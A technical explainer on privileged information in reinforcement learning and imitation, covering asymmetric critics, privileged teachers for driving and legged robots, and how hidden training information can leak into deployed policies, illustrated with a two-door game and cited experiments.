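# Privileged teachers and critics in training, and how hidden information reaches the deployed policy

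## What the training process sees and what the deployed policy sees

In machine learning, privileged information is information that some part of the training process can read but the finished system cannot. A robot's controller may learn in a simulator that records the exact position of every object, then run on a machine with a single camera. A language model may learn from worked solutions that users won't supply. Engineers use privileged information because it makes training faster or more reliable. This often causes no problems, but sometimes the finished system behaves in ways that would make sense only if it still had the information. To see when this happens, one has to track which components read which information and which components remain after training.

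### Acting on incomplete information

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the environment responds, and the agent receives a numerical score called the reward. An episode is one run from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its inputs into actions. Training adjusts the policy's weights, the numerical parameters of its neural network, to raise the average return, which is the total reward in an episode.

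In the simplest models, the agent sees everything relevant to its choice. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gave artificial intelligence researchers a standard treatment of the harder case where it doesn't, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The paper's opening example is a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. The hidden state is the true situation, including the robot's position. The robot receives an observation that depends on the hidden state but isn't enough to identify it. Because many places look alike, a good policy has to act on the history, the record of past actions and observations.

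Histories grow without limit, but a belief can replace them. A belief is the probability of each hidden state given the history. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where T is the probability that the action leads from s to s′ and O is the probability of the observation once there. Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for a row of four squares, the third of which is a recognisable goal while the others look identical. The robot starts with equal belief in squares one, two and four, and its moves succeed nine times in ten. It moves east and does not see the goal: its belief is now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves east again, still without seeing the goal, and the belief in square four rises to 0.736.

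A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that no further detail of the past would help the agent earn more reward. An action is justified if it is a good one under the belief that the policy's own inputs support. The same standard applies to checking, because the POMDP framework does not distinguish between actions that gather information and actions that change the world. A check is worthwhile when the reward it makes possible exceeds the reward lost by checking.

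### Which parts survive training

Training usually involves a critic or a teacher as well as a policy and a reward. A critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, and the training procedure compares these estimates with what happened to decide which actions to reinforce. A teacher supplies target behaviour, and training pushes the policy, called the student, to match it. The critic or the teacher may receive the hidden state while the policy receives only the history. The method is called asymmetric actor-critic when the critic receives the hidden state, and a well-known version with a teacher is called learning by cheating.

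Only the policy is deployed. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) calls the critic "merely a training construct", since the agent does not need it to operate. The deployed policy does not need the teacher or the reward either, though engineers may keep measuring the reward. Privileged information can therefore reach the deployed policy only through training updates to the policy's weights. This can happen even without a critic or a teacher, because in a POMDP the reward itself depends on the hidden state.

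The general idea comes from outside reinforcement learning. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, named it learning using privileged information; an earlier version had called the information "hidden". An ordinary classifier learns from pairs (x, y), an input and its correct label. Theirs learns from triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is a teacher's extra comment on the example, but the learned rule must still take only x as input. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of a classifier that sorts raw biopsy images into cancer and non-cancer. Pathologists' written reports on past patients can guide its training, even though no report will be available during an operation.

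The original explanation of how x* can help a rule that never reads it concerns support vector machines, classifiers that place the widest possible margin between two classes. When the classes overlap, the training procedure must also estimate each example's slack, which is how far the example strays across the margin. This adds one unknown per example. If an ideal teacher supplied the slacks, the error would shrink in proportion to 1/ℓ for ℓ examples, instead of 1/√ℓ. In Vapnik and Izmailov's illustration, this reduces the number of examples needed from 100,000 to 320. No real teacher knows the slacks, but a pathologist's remarks can help estimate them by indicating which images are hard.

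Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of recent training methods for language models, draw from this work the principle that the help is there to improve learning and the student should not copy it. In the 2009 design, the final decision rule has no input for the privileged information. But training with that information still changes the rule's parameters, as intended, so the lack of an input is a weaker guarantee than it may seem.

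### Two doors

A small game shows what can go wrong. A prize is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Opening the right door gives a reward of 1, opening the wrong door gives 0, and either ends the episode. Before opening a door, the agent can look, which reveals where the prize is but reduces its total reward by 0.1.

An agent that guesses earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 on average. An agent that looks first and then opens the correct door earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the most any policy can earn using only the agent's own inputs. An informed agent, which receives the location without looking, opens the correct door at once and earns 1.0.

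Whether the agent should look first depends on how confident it is about where the prize is. If the more likely door has probability p, opening it immediately gives an expected reward of p, so looking is better only when p is below 0.9. An agent with good evidence that the prize is on the left may be right to open that door without looking. Failing to look is a mistake only when the policy's inputs leave real doubt about where the prize is.

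*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses nearly the same game, called TigerDoor, with listening instead of looking. Both games are based on the harsher tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, in which opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and identifies the correct side only 85% of the time. Over a long run, the best policy in the tiger problem is to keep listening until one side has been indicated two more times than the other.

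### Two forms of leakage

Leakage occurs when privileged information affects the deployed policy in a way that the policy's own inputs do not justify. It takes two forms, and either can occur in the two-door game.

Suppose that the designers intend the fifty-fifty game, but the prize sits behind the left door in every training episode. The policy has no input that gives the location. Write q_L and q_R for the probabilities that it opens the left or right door at once, and q_look for the probability that it looks and then opens the correct one. Its expected return in training is

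q_L + 0.9 q_look

which is greatest when q_L = 1. Training by reward alone therefore favours a policy that opens the left door without looking. This is stored information: the weights themselves carry the hidden fact. In the game the designers had in mind, the policy earns 0.5. If the prize moves permanently to the right, it earns nothing.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in CoinRun, a simple platform video game. In their training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed it at random instead, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The parallel is imperfect, since the coin was visible on the screen and the agents didn't need to take any extra action to see it. They had learned a regularity of the training levels and acted on it instead of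 on what they could see.

Now let the prize move at random between episodes, and let a student learn from an informed teacher. The teacher opens the left door in half the episodes and the right door in the other half, and it never looks. At the start of every episode the student's history is the same, namely empty. The usual training objective penalises the student by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's action, which averages to

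−½ ln q_L − ½ ln q_R

The minimum is at q_L = q_R = ½ and q_look = 0, because any probability assigned to looking has to come from one of the doors. So the student guesses and earns 0.5, the same figure Li and colleagues give for TigerDoor. Its weights contain no information about where the prize is, yet it acts as if informed, because it has picked up the habit of going straight to a door, which suits only an agent that knows the answer.

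A model built from an informed expert's choices can also make wrong predictions about the results of its own choices. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A sequence model is built from the recorded choices of an expert who was told where the prize was. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because the expert's choice always matched the prize in the records, but the correct probability is still one half. The proposed solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about what was already in the boxes.

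The average returns of the various policies are as follows.

| Policy | Prize always left | Prize redrawn each episode | Prize always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, then opens | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Informed agent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stored "left" in training | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Copied an informed teacher (redrawn prize) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two faulty policies have the same score in the intended game, but an evaluator can tell them apart by moving the prize to a fixed side or by watching which doors they open.

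Work on language models uses the word "leakage" both for a model acting as if it had hidden information and for its weights storing that information. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model as the student, but with privileged text, such as a reference solution, added to its prompt. After training, the student acted as if it had a solution to consult, objecting that its own calculation disagreed with "the reference solution" when its prompt contained none. But the paper explains leakage by saying that training encodes correlations between question and solution in the weights, which is a claim about stored information. Robert and Qader come closer to separating the two senses when they write that privileged information harms a student that must "presuppose or memorize" it.

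Both forms differ from intended transfer, where the designers want the information to end up in the policy. Sometimes they want the policy to learn to infer the information. Once the two-door agent has looked, its history contains the location, so the teacher's choice of door is a good target to copy. Robert and Qader state the general condition that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives when it runs. In other cases the designers want the fact itself in the weights, as with the layout of a building that a robot will never leave. Such a fact gets there the same way "left" did in the two-door game. Whether it counts as leakage depends on the designers' purpose and on whether the fact still holds in deployment, neither of which can be determined from the weights.

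### Fixed and resampled hidden information

A hidden fact may stay the same throughout training, or the environment may redraw it each episode. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a puzzle with both kinds. The first of several doors gives a reward of 1 but opens only with an unknown code, which never changes. The other doors need no code. One of them, chosen at random each episode, gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. The policy can learn the code by trial and error and store it in its weights, but it cannot do the same for which door gives 2, because that is redrawn each episode. Without knowing this door, the best policy is to enter the code and take the reward of 1. A student that copies a teacher that knows this door instead picks at random among the doors without codes, and with four doors in all, its average reward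 is −2/3.

The same division runs through the two-door game. With a fixed prize, every rewarded episode pushes the weights towards the same door, and the pushes add up. Copying an informed teacher gives the same result, since that teacher always opens the left door. With a resampled prize, the expected return is

½ (q_L + q_R) + 0.9 q_look

so pushes towards left and right cancel on average and looking comes out ahead. Resampling therefore protects against storing a particular location. It does nothing for the student of an informed teacher, who still learns to guess. What training can store under resampling is the frequency of each location. If the prize lies on the left 95% of the time, in deployment as in training, a policy that opens the left door at once is acting on a sound belief, and nothing has leaked.

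A policy can also learn to infer a hidden fact that is resampled during training. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) describes meta-reinforcement learning as a setting where some parameters vary from episode to episode but stay fixed within one, and a policy with memory can use the early part of an episode to identify them. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar result using an informed teacher. Its running example has three doors and a target that stays the same for several attempts before the environment draws a new one. A student trained only to copy the teacher's runs picks a door at random every time and needs three attempts on average to find the target. The paper's method first lets the student make its own attempts, then trains it to predict the teacher's choice given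 the record of those attempts. After the student fails at the first door, the teacher always chooses one of the other two, so the student learns to rule out doors it has tried, and the average falls to two attempts.

This works because the student learns something from a failed attempt and can then try again. In the two-door game, opening either door ends the episode, so the student cannot try again. The teacher never looks, whatever has happened so far, so a student that matches its choices would not learn to look either.

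Some cases fall between fixed and resampled. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved their agents' pursuit of it. In a maze game, however, where the cheese was somewhere within a region in the upper right corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

Whether a fact counts as fixed also depends on what the policy can tell apart. Suppose the prize moves between episodes, but the walls are red whenever it is on the left and blue whenever it is on the right. The location varies across episodes but is constant for each wall colour, so the weights can store the pairing. A set of mathematics problems has the same structure. The answer changes from one problem to the next, but each problem has the same answer every time it appears in training, and the policy can identify the problem from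 its wording.

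## Critics that see the hidden state

A policy can learn from its total rewards alone. The training program runs an episode, adds up the reward, and makes every action in the episode more likely if the total was high. Learning this way is slow, because one piece of luck can outweigh everything else the policy did. In actor-critic methods, the policy is the "actor" and the critic estimates future reward. The program can then credit an action for raising the expected reward even if the episode later goes badly.

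### How a critic trains a policy

Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a common version, repeats a short cycle. The policy acts for one or more episodes while the program records each history h, action a and reward r. The critic estimates V(h), the return to expect from that history onwards under the current policy. The program then computes a temporal-difference error for each action:

δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h)

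h′ is the history including the action and the observation that followed it, and the discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1 that gives later rewards less weight. V(h) is the estimate before the action and r + γV(h′) is the revised estimate after it, so a positive error means the result was better than expected. The program adjusts the policy's weights to make actions with positive errors more likely and those with negative errors less likely. It also adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared errors, then repeats the cycle.

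The policy gradient theorem explains why this raises the average return, J:

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(hₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here π(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h under the policy, and Q(h, a) is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. The gradient ∇J is the change in the weights that raises J fastest. The formula combines the changes that make each action more likely, each multiplied by that action's Q. Subtracting V(h) from Q leaves the average the same, because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so an equal push on all of them has no effect. If the critic is accurate, δ equals Q − V on average. An estimate of the gradient is unbiased if it equals ∇J on average.

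### Giving the critic the simulator's state

The critic in this cycle does not need to read the same inputs as the policy. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used this freedom in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* to train a robot arm in simulation. They gave the policy camera images and the critic the simulator's state. In their simplest task, moving a particle to a target, the state was four numbers and the image had 100 × 100 pixels in three colour channels.

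At each step the simulator renders an image of its state, and the policy chooses an action from the image, with some random noise so that it tries new actions. The program stores the state, image, action and reward together. Later it draws stored steps at random, training the critic on the states and the policy on the images. The underlying algorithm is deep deterministic policy gradient. Unlike in A2C, the critic scores a state and an action together, and the program adjusts the policy's response to each image to raise the score for the matching state.

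Pinto and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm, without further training, on three tasks: picking up a block, pushing it forward and moving it to a target. The policies succeeded in all five trials of each task, while policies whose critics took images as input failed every trial. Five trials per task is a small sample. The asymmetry was also not enough by itself. The policies failed every trial when the simulator did not randomise its textures, lighting and camera position, or when training left out hindsight experience replay, which reuses failed attempts by treating whatever they reached as the goal.

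Engineers have since used the method widely. In *Reinformed Dreamer*, Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026) credit asymmetric critics with strong results, citing work on controlling fusion plasmas, racing drones and playing table tennis.

Baisero and Amato point out, however, that the robot's camera had a nearly complete, unobstructed view of the workspace, so the images contained the same information as the state in a less convenient form. They prove that a critic given only the state introduces no bias if each observation corresponds to exactly one state and the policy acts on its latest observation. The robot experiments therefore show that a critic learns faster from a compact description. They provide little evidence about what happens when the state contains facts that the policy has to find out.

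### Why the state alone is not enough

The two-door game does contain such a fact. Its hidden state is the location of the prize, and looking does not change the location. A critic that reads only the state therefore gives the same estimate before and after a look. With one-step estimates and no discounting (γ = 1), the temporal-difference error for looking is

δ = −0.1 + V(s) − V(s) = −0.1

whatever V(s) happens to be. Now take a policy that almost always guesses but, on the rare occasions when it looks, opens the door where it saw the prize. Its average return is about 0.5 wherever the prize is. Opening a door without looking produces an error of +0.5 half the time and −0.5 half the time, which averages to zero. Since looking scores −0.1, training makes it rarer still, even though a policy that always looked would earn 0.9.

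A policy that already looks often enough can escape this. If it looks in a fraction q of episodes, the critic's errors balance out when V(s) = 0.5 + 0.4q. Guessing then has an average error of −0.4q, while looking stays at −0.1. Training with this critic therefore makes looking more frequent only if q is above one quarter, and gradually eliminates looking if q is below that.

The problem arises because the program uses the critic's estimate in place of the rewards from the rest of the episode. If it waited for the episode to end and used the actual total, looking would score 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 even with the state-only critic. But waiting would bring back much of the noise that the critic is meant to remove.

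Baisero and Amato conclude that the state value V(s) is generally ill-defined, because the agent acts on its history and the state alone does not determine what it will do next. Many histories can lead to the same state, so defining V(s) requires the probability of each history given the state. These histories differ in length, and without a specified time step there is no single distribution over them. Training still runs, but the critic has no fixed target because its estimates depend on the mixture of histories in recent episodes.

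Even where V(s) is well-defined, it can be wrong for a particular history. Baisero and Amato give an example with two permanent states, good and bad, which are equally likely at the start. The good state always produces the observation "good", while the bad state produces "good" or "bad" at random. Choosing the action "good" earns 1, and the policy repeats its latest observation. After an initial "good", the belief in the good state is 2/3, and the policy is certain to earn 1 on this step. But a state-only critic assigns the bad state only 1/2 for this step, because the policy chooses "good" there half the time on average. The critic's value for this step, averaged over the belief, is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, which is 1/6 too low.

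Their general proof uses two histories that produce the same belief about the state but lead the policy to act differently and have different expected returns. Averaging V(s) over the belief gives the same number for both histories, so that average must be wrong for at least one.

### Averaging over the belief

The remedy is to give the critic the history as well as the state. Write Q(h, s, a) for the expected return when the history is h, the hidden state is s and the policy takes action a. Anyone who knows only the history has to average over the states it leaves possible, using the belief b:

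Q(h, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(h, s, a)

This is an instance of the law of total expectation, and it holds for every policy. It carries over to the policy gradient because the policy chooses its action from the history alone. Among all training steps with a given history and action, the hidden states therefore occur in the proportions b(s). The factor ∇ log π(a | h) is the same in all of them, so averaging affects only Q:

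E[ Q(h, s, a) ∇ log π(a | h) ] = E[ Σₛ b(s) Q(h, s, a) ∇ log π(a | h) ] = E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log π(a | h) ]

The original theorem requires this last expression. Baisero and Amato call the result the asymmetric policy gradient theorem. By the same argument, the program can subtract V(h, s) as a baseline, because the choice of action is independent of s given the history.

At the start of the two-door game, the history is empty and the belief assigns probability one half to each door. Q for opening the left door is 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it is not, so it averages 0.5. Q for looking is 0.9 in both cases. Although the critic sees the prize's location, averaging its values over the belief favors looking, which is the better choice for a policy that cannot see the location.

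The temporal-difference error now comes out right as well. For the policy that mostly guesses, V(h, s) is 0.5 before a look and 1 afterwards, since the policy then opens the correct door. Looking therefore scores

δ = −0.1 + 1 − 0.5 = +0.4

compared with an average of zero for guessing. This gap of 0.4 stays the same however often the policy already looks. It does depend on the policy making use of what it saw. If the policy still opened a door at random after looking, looking would score −0.1 with this critic too, and rightly so, since it would cost something and bring no benefit. Looking becomes worthwhile once the policy opens the correct door afterwards more than 60% of the time.

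### What the experiments found

Baisero and Amato compared critics on eight navigation tasks, repeating every combination of method and settings 20 times. In one, Heaven-Hell, the agent stands in a forked corridor. One exit, heaven, gives a reward of 1, and the other, hell, gives −1. A priest at a separate dead end reveals which is which. As in the two-door game, the state records where the agent is and where heaven is, but not whether the agent has visited the priest.

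On both versions of Heaven-Hell, only the critic with history and state led to a policy that solved the task. That critic was among the best in all eight tasks, and it beat both alternatives in two shopping tasks. The state-only critic did well in one task. It failed outright in four, led slowly to a mediocre policy in two, and in the last its policy improved and then collapsed.

The paper also tracked the critics' estimates at the fork in the larger Heaven-Hell task. The state-only critic gave identical values before and after a visit to the priest. The critic with both inputs learned to give higher values after a visit, and the policy needs that difference to learn that the detour is worth making.

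An ordinary critic that reads only the history also failed at Heaven-Hell, although it is unbiased in theory. Being unbiased does not help much if the critic never learns accurate values, and turning a long history into a useful summary is hard. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state helps by acting as a rough hint about the belief. If they are right, a state drawn at random from the belief would work equally well, and programs use the true state because the simulator already provides it.

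### When a critic with extra information learns faster

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) formalizes part of the benefit. Real policies compress their history into a memory of limited size, so two histories that support different beliefs may leave the same memory, which the paper calls aliasing. For example, a memory that recorded that the agent had looked, but not what it saw, would be aliased. The full history identifies the door with certainty, while the memory supports only a fifty-fifty belief.

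The paper bounds the error of a critic after a finite number of updates, K. For a critic that reads only the memory, the bound is a sum of four terms:

error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias

The term ε_td comes from learning on limited data and shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/4). ε_app reflects limits on the functions the critic can represent, and ε_shift reflects a mismatch between the situations sampled in training and those that follow a few steps later. The aliasing term grows with the distance between the belief based on the full history and the belief based on the memory, and more training does not reduce it. The aliasing term is zero for a critic that reads both the memory and the hidden state, and a second term with the same cause disappears from the bound on the policy's performance.

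However, another term in the bound, for the error in fitting the gradient, may be larger with the asymmetric critic, because the program has to fit values that vary with the hidden state using features that depend only on the memory. The analysis also assumes a fixed memory and a critic that is a weighted sum of given features, whereas the experiments use neural networks. The bounds are upper limits on error, so a smaller bound does not guarantee faster learning in any particular task. Lambrechts and colleagues note that Cai and colleagues had separately proved the sample efficiency of a related algorithm that approximates beliefs.

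Designers often have some extra information but not the whole state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradient stays unbiased when the critic reads the history together with any signal that depends on the hidden state. The proof is the same averaging argument with the signal in place of s. The signal could be a single sensor reading, or even the action that an informed expert would take. In the two-door game, the expert's action reveals where the prize is. A policy whose critic reads that action would learn to look, whereas a student trained to copy the expert would stop looking.

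The gradient stays unbiased whichever privileged signal the critic receives, but some signals don't improve performance. Ebi and colleagues tested their method on twelve tasks, with 20 runs of each. In Car-Flag, a task similar to Heaven-Hell, a critic whose only privileged information was the car's velocity outperformed one that received the full state. In a card-matching game, the full-state critic performed poorly, probably because its input included many irrelevant details. In one memory task, the critic without privileged information performed best.

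They also built artificial environments with five state features and let the policy observe two of them. In one environment, the reward depended almost entirely on two of the hidden features. A critic given those two and the two observed features scored about 123,000, compared with 119,000 for a critic given all five and 106,000 for one given no extra information. The standard deviations over ten runs were around 16,000 to 18,000, so the advantage of leaving out the third hidden feature could be due to chance.

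### A critic that has read the solution

Language models can have privileged critics too. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write short computer programs for a user whose first request leaves out important details. The model can exchange up to ten messages with the user before submitting its code, and it succeeds if the code passes ten hidden tests. A second language model plays the user and answers questions by consulting a reference solution. Like looking in the two-door game, asking a question uses up a turn and supplies information the model needs later.

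The critic reads the dialogue and the reference solution, while the policy reads only the dialogue. Zhou and colleagues trained the critic on pairs of recorded dialogues about the same task, so that it gave higher scores to the messages in the more successful one. They then had the policy propose 16 messages at each turn and used the critic to rank them. Finally, they used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the policy more likely to produce messages from the top half of the ranking and less likely to produce those from the bottom half.

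The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on tasks that it had not met in training.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4% |
| Copying successful dialogues | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole dialogues, without a critic | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic reads the dialogue only | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL, critic also reads the reference solution | 40.4% |

A critic without the reference solution did worse than no critic, so the gain depends on the privileged information. But when Zhou and colleagues gave the solution to a language model they had not trained as a critic, its choices brought only limited improvement, and it tended to judge messages by their length and format.

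The theorems about unbiased gradients do not cover this method, because it uses the critic's scores only to rank messages and ignores the size of the scores. In the two-door game, a critic that scored actions correctly would give 1 to the door with the prize, 0.9 to looking and 0 to the other door. Looking would therefore rank above each door in half the episodes and below it in the other half, so looking and guessing would tie in the rankings even though looking earns far more on average. In the programming tasks, any loss from ignoring the size of the scores was evidently smaller than the benefit of a better-informed critic.

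### What an unbiased gradient guarantees about leakage

A critic that sees the hidden fact produces exactly the same average policy update as one that doesn't, provided that the environment redraws the fact for every episode, the critic reads both history and state and has accurate values, and the policy and critic have separate weights. The pushes towards the two doors cancel over many episodes, as they do in training by reward alone, so on average nothing about the current episode's hidden fact reaches the policy. The policy also doesn't learn to act as if it knew the fact, because looking keeps its full value.

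The guarantee is weaker in practice because the critic has to learn its values. A critic that receives both inputs may come to rely on the state and make little use of the history, particularly early in training, before it has learned to summarise the history. To that extent, it behaves like a state-only critic and undervalues actions that gather information.

Cancellation also takes many episodes. Baisero and Amato computed each update from two episodes, and in the two-door game the prize would be on the same side in both episodes half the time, so a single update can favour one door. Fresh episodes will tend to correct this, but a fixed set of recorded episodes may not. A set of ten has five prizes on each side only about a quarter of the time, and a program that reuses the set keeps reinforcing any imbalance.

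If the hidden fact never changes, there is nothing to cancel. An unbiased critic preserves the gradient of the training reward, and that reward favours storing a fixed fact, as it did when the prize was always on the left. The same applies to a programming task that always has the same reference solution. Zhou and colleagues observed that training a model to copy successful dialogues, a method with no critic, often just taught it to memorise the solution to each training task.

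The theorem also covers only updates made through the policy's own gradient. Baisero and Amato kept separate weights for the policy and the critic, as did Ebi and colleagues in their navigation tasks. If the two networks share layers, training the critic changes part of the policy directly, and the averaging argument does not apply to those changes.

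## Teachers that see the hidden state

A privileged teacher shows the student which action to take at every step, whereas a privileged critic only scores actions that the policy has tried, so a student with a teacher usually learns faster. As in the two-door game, though, the student doesn't learn to take an action that its teacher never takes, even if that action would be useful. Cars and walking robots trained this way have still done very well because they seldom need such an action.

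### Learning to drive by cheating

In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) wanted a simulated car to follow directions through a town using one forward-facing camera. Earlier systems had learned to copy an expert driver directly from camera images, with limited success. Chen and colleagues argued that such a system has to learn to see and to act at the same time, so they separated the two tasks.

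Chen and colleagues trained the teacher first. It reads a map of the 64-metre square around the car, with separate layers for the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. It outputs waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next, based on the map, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". A conventional controller converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and braking. The teacher learned by imitating four hours of driving by a handcrafted autopilot, which also used the simulator's internal state. Chen and colleagues randomly rotated and shifted the maps, along with the correct waypoints, so that the teacher also learned to steer back into its lane.

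The student reads the camera image I, the speed v and the command, and outputs waypoints too. Its training minimises the average distance between its waypoints and the teacher's:

loss = E[ ‖P(f(I, v)) − f*(M, v)‖₁ ]

Here f is the student, f* is the teacher, M is the map, and P converts positions in the camera's view to positions on the map.

### Correcting the student on its own drives

In recorded drives, the expert stays in its lane, so a student that drifts towards the kerb sees a view that the recordings lack, and it may then drift further. DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, addresses this by collecting training data while the student drives. The program records every situation the student reaches, and the teacher gives the action it would take in each one. The program adds these pairs to the training data, and the student trains on them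 before driving again. Unlike a recording, a trained teacher can supply actions for new situations, because the simulator provides a map wherever the student has gone.

The teacher can also produce waypoints for commands the car wasn't given. When the car is turning left at a junction, the teacher can also provide waypoints for turning right, going straight and following the lane. Chen and colleagues call this white-box supervision, and it gives the student four training examples from each image.

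They measured what each ingredient contributed on navigation routes in a town and weather that the student had not met in training.

| Training method | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Student copies the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Student copies the teacher on recorded drives | 16% |
| The same, plus corrections on the student's own drives | 64% |
| Recorded drives, with answers for all four commands | 96% |
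| Both additions | 100% |

The benefit came from being able to query the privileged teacher about other situations and other commands. Adding the teacher without those queries achieved nothing. The direct method may look worse here than it should, because Chen and colleagues left out the noise that earlier projects had added to their training drives.

In 2019, the system became the first to complete every route in the original benchmark for the CARLA simulator, though that benchmark did not count collisions or running red lights as failures. On NoCrash, a stricter benchmark, it completed 85% of routes in dense traffic with a new town and new weather, compared with 67% for the previous best system. On a newer version of the simulator, the student completed only 39%, but the teacher completed only 45%. On empty roads in the same weather, the teacher completed every route and the student completed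 70%, so the student's failures there came from perception.

Later driving projects continued to use a privileged expert. *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022) used training data from 32 hours of simulated driving by an agent that was trained with reinforcement learning and took a bird's-eye map as input.

### Legged robots

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross rough ground without a camera. Their teacher received the simulator's exact values for the robot's hidden state: terrain height around each foot, contact forces, friction and any pushes on the body. Unlike the driving teacher, it learned by reinforcement, with a reward for moving in the commanded direction.

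Inside the teacher, one part of the network compresses the privileged information into a short list of numbers, l*, and another part uses l* to choose an action a*. The student receives only a recent history of the robot's own joint positions, orientation and movements. It produces its own versions, l and a, and training minimises

loss = (a* − a)² + (l* − l)²

With the second term, the student is trained to infer what the teacher knew about the ground as well as to copy the teacher's movements. Lee and colleagues also used DAgger, so the student trained on its own stumbles.

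When Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of network by reinforcement learning without a teacher, it failed to learn to balance and walk. A student with two seconds of history climbed higher steps than one with a single reading, and a sideways push moved it 35.5% less far off course. They then trained a separate network to recover the terrain from the student's internal activity. When a front foot struck a step, this network's estimate of the height of the ground ahead rose and became less certain. Without being programmed to do so, the robot lifted the foot higher on its next stride.

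Miki, Lee and colleagues added a terrain map built from depth sensors in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022). Such maps are often wrong because deep snow looks solid and a reflective floor can look like a trench. The simulator therefore shifted or corrupted the map during the student's training, and made it useless in a tenth of episodes. The student combines the map with its body sensors in a "belief state", which is a learned list of numbers rather than a table of probabilities. It is trained both to match the teacher's actions and to reconstruct the true terrain from those numbers.

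In one test, the robot approached a foam block that its sensors registered as solid. It prepared to step up but sank into the foam. It then lowered its estimate of the ground's height and kept the lower estimate after lifting its foot. The robot also completed a 2.2-kilometre Alpine hike without falling. The hike took 78 minutes, compared with a hiking planner's estimate of 76.

*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes each simulated environment e by 17 numbers for the robot's load, motor strength, friction and terrain height. An encoder μ compresses these into eight numbers, z = μ(e), and a base policy uses z, the robot's current state and its previous action to choose joint positions. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and base policy together. Another network, the adaptation module, then learns to estimate z from the last half-second of states and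 actions. This is possible because the same command moves a joint differently on ice or under a heavy load.

In this design, the base policy stays the same and only the source of z changes. The adaptation module trains on walks guided by its own estimates, which are random at first, while the simulator supplies the correct z for each moment. If it trained only on walks guided by the true z, its data would be mostly smooth walking, with few examples of walking that goes badly.

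Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulated conditions slightly more extreme than those in training. The robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, close to the 76.2% it achieved when given the true z. A policy trained to cope with every condition without identifying it reached 62.4%, and the base policy without the adaptation module reached 52.1%. When the robot estimated the environment's physical parameters instead of z, it succeeded in only 56.5%. Conditions that call for the same movement can share a z, so the robot doesn't have to tell them apart.

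Chen and colleagues got a similar result with cars. A system that predicted the whole map from the camera image and drove from it completed at most 65% of routes in the test town, because small errors in unfamiliar views spoiled the map. However, the comparison is biased towards their main method, since the map predictor was not trained on its own drives.

According to the review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), researchers adopted this approach, called privileged learning, because training a complex policy from scratch on a long sensor history is slow and difficult.

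### What the student must be able to reconstruct

In all these projects, the student can reconstruct most of what the teacher knew, or at least the part that affects the next action. The camera shows the other cars, a slipping foot reveals low friction, and a blocked foot reveals a step. The student also gets this evidence just by copying the teacher's behavior. An informed teacher has no reason to test the ground, but walking on it gives the student the readings it needs.

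The two-door game fails this second requirement, and a walking robot can fail it too when it nears a drop. Miki and colleagues report that when the terrain map cannot show what lies beyond a narrow cliff or around a stepping stone, their policy acts as if the ground continues, and the robot may step off and fall. They suggest that a policy that explicitly tracked its uncertainty might probe with a foot first. But a teacher with a perfect map would never demonstrate probing, so the student would have to learn it some other way.

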